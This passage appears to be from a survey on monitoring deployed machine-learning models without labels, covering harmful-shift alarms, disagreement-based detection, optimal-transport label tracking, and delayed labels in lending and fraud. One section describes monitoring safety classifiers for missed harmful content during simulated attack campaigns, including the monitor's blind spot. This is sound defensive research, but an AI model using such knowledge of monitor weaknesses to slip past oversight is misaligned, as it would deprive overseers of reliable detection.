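Some monitors only raise an alarm and don't estimate the metric. In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou and colleagues (2024) adapt a method that tracks a model's errors as labels arrive. The original method raises an alarm when the lower confidence limit on the current error rate exceeds the acceptable level. Its confidence limits remain valid however often one checks them, so false alarms don't add up over daily checks. Amoukou and colleagues replace the missing labels with the output of a second model trained to predict the first model's errors. How well false alarms are controlled then depends on how well the second model works after a shift.

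*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* instead bases its alarm on disagreement between models. The alarm is meant to stay off when a shift is harmless. The tests included a large dataset from hospital internal medicine.

Sandoval and Topcu monitor safety classifiers with small models that read a classifier's internal state and estimate the probability that its verdict is wrong. As with their calibration maps, they use a separate model for each type of verdict, and raise an alarm if the number of suspicious verdicts stays high. This matters because harmful content the classifier misses appears as ordinary "safe" traffic and doesn't change the number of items blocked.

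Sandoval and Topcu tested the monitor on ten simulated attack campaigns, each using a category of harm that the small models had not seen in training. After 2,000 items of normal traffic, the share of attack items rose steadily from zero to 30% over the next 19,000 items. The monitor raised an alarm in all 100 runs, at a median attack share of 11.5%. At that rate of increase, about 400 attack items had arrived by then. They acknowledge that the monitor can miss changes that don't affect its counts of suspicious verdicts.

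*Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention* (Koebler et al., 2025) estimates performance under gradual shifts by carrying labels forward. It uses optimal transport to match the inputs at each time step to those at the step before.

Small steps help because they can track groups of borrowers as their inputs change. Suppose two groups, one that defaults and one that repays, form clusters of points on opposite sides of a circle. If the clusters slowly rotate by half a turn, they swap places. The final inputs look exactly like the original ones, so CBPE would report the original accuracy, although every prediction that used to be right is now wrong. Matching each month's points to the previous month's would follow the clusters around the circle and keep the labels with the right group.

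This fails if the groups swap places overnight, because there are no intermediate steps to follow. Matching errors can also accumulate. If 2% of labels go to the wrong point each month, about 21% will have done so at least once after a year. Koebler and colleagues therefore also estimate the uncertainty and use it to decide when to request new labels.

### Comparing estimates with new labels

Labels eventually reveal concept shift, but the first ones to arrive can be misleading. A bank learns of a default when the borrower stops paying, but learns of full repayment only at the end of the loan. Suppose a bank lends to 1,000 people in a month, and 100 of them will default, half within six months. By then the bank has 50 labels, all of them defaults. The share of these that the model predicted correctly is its recall on early defaults, not its accuracy on all 1,000 borrowers.

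Some labels never arrive. If the bank rejects everyone the model expects to default, it can't learn how many of them would have repaid, so it can't check the precision estimate. It could approve a small random sample of these applicants to find out, but this would lead to some extra defaults.

In fraud detection, investigators can check a random sample of transactions without waiting for complaints. If they check 500 transactions and the true accuracy is 82%, the measured accuracy has a standard deviation of 1.7 points. A sample of this size is usually enough to reveal a 6-point fall that CBPE has missed.
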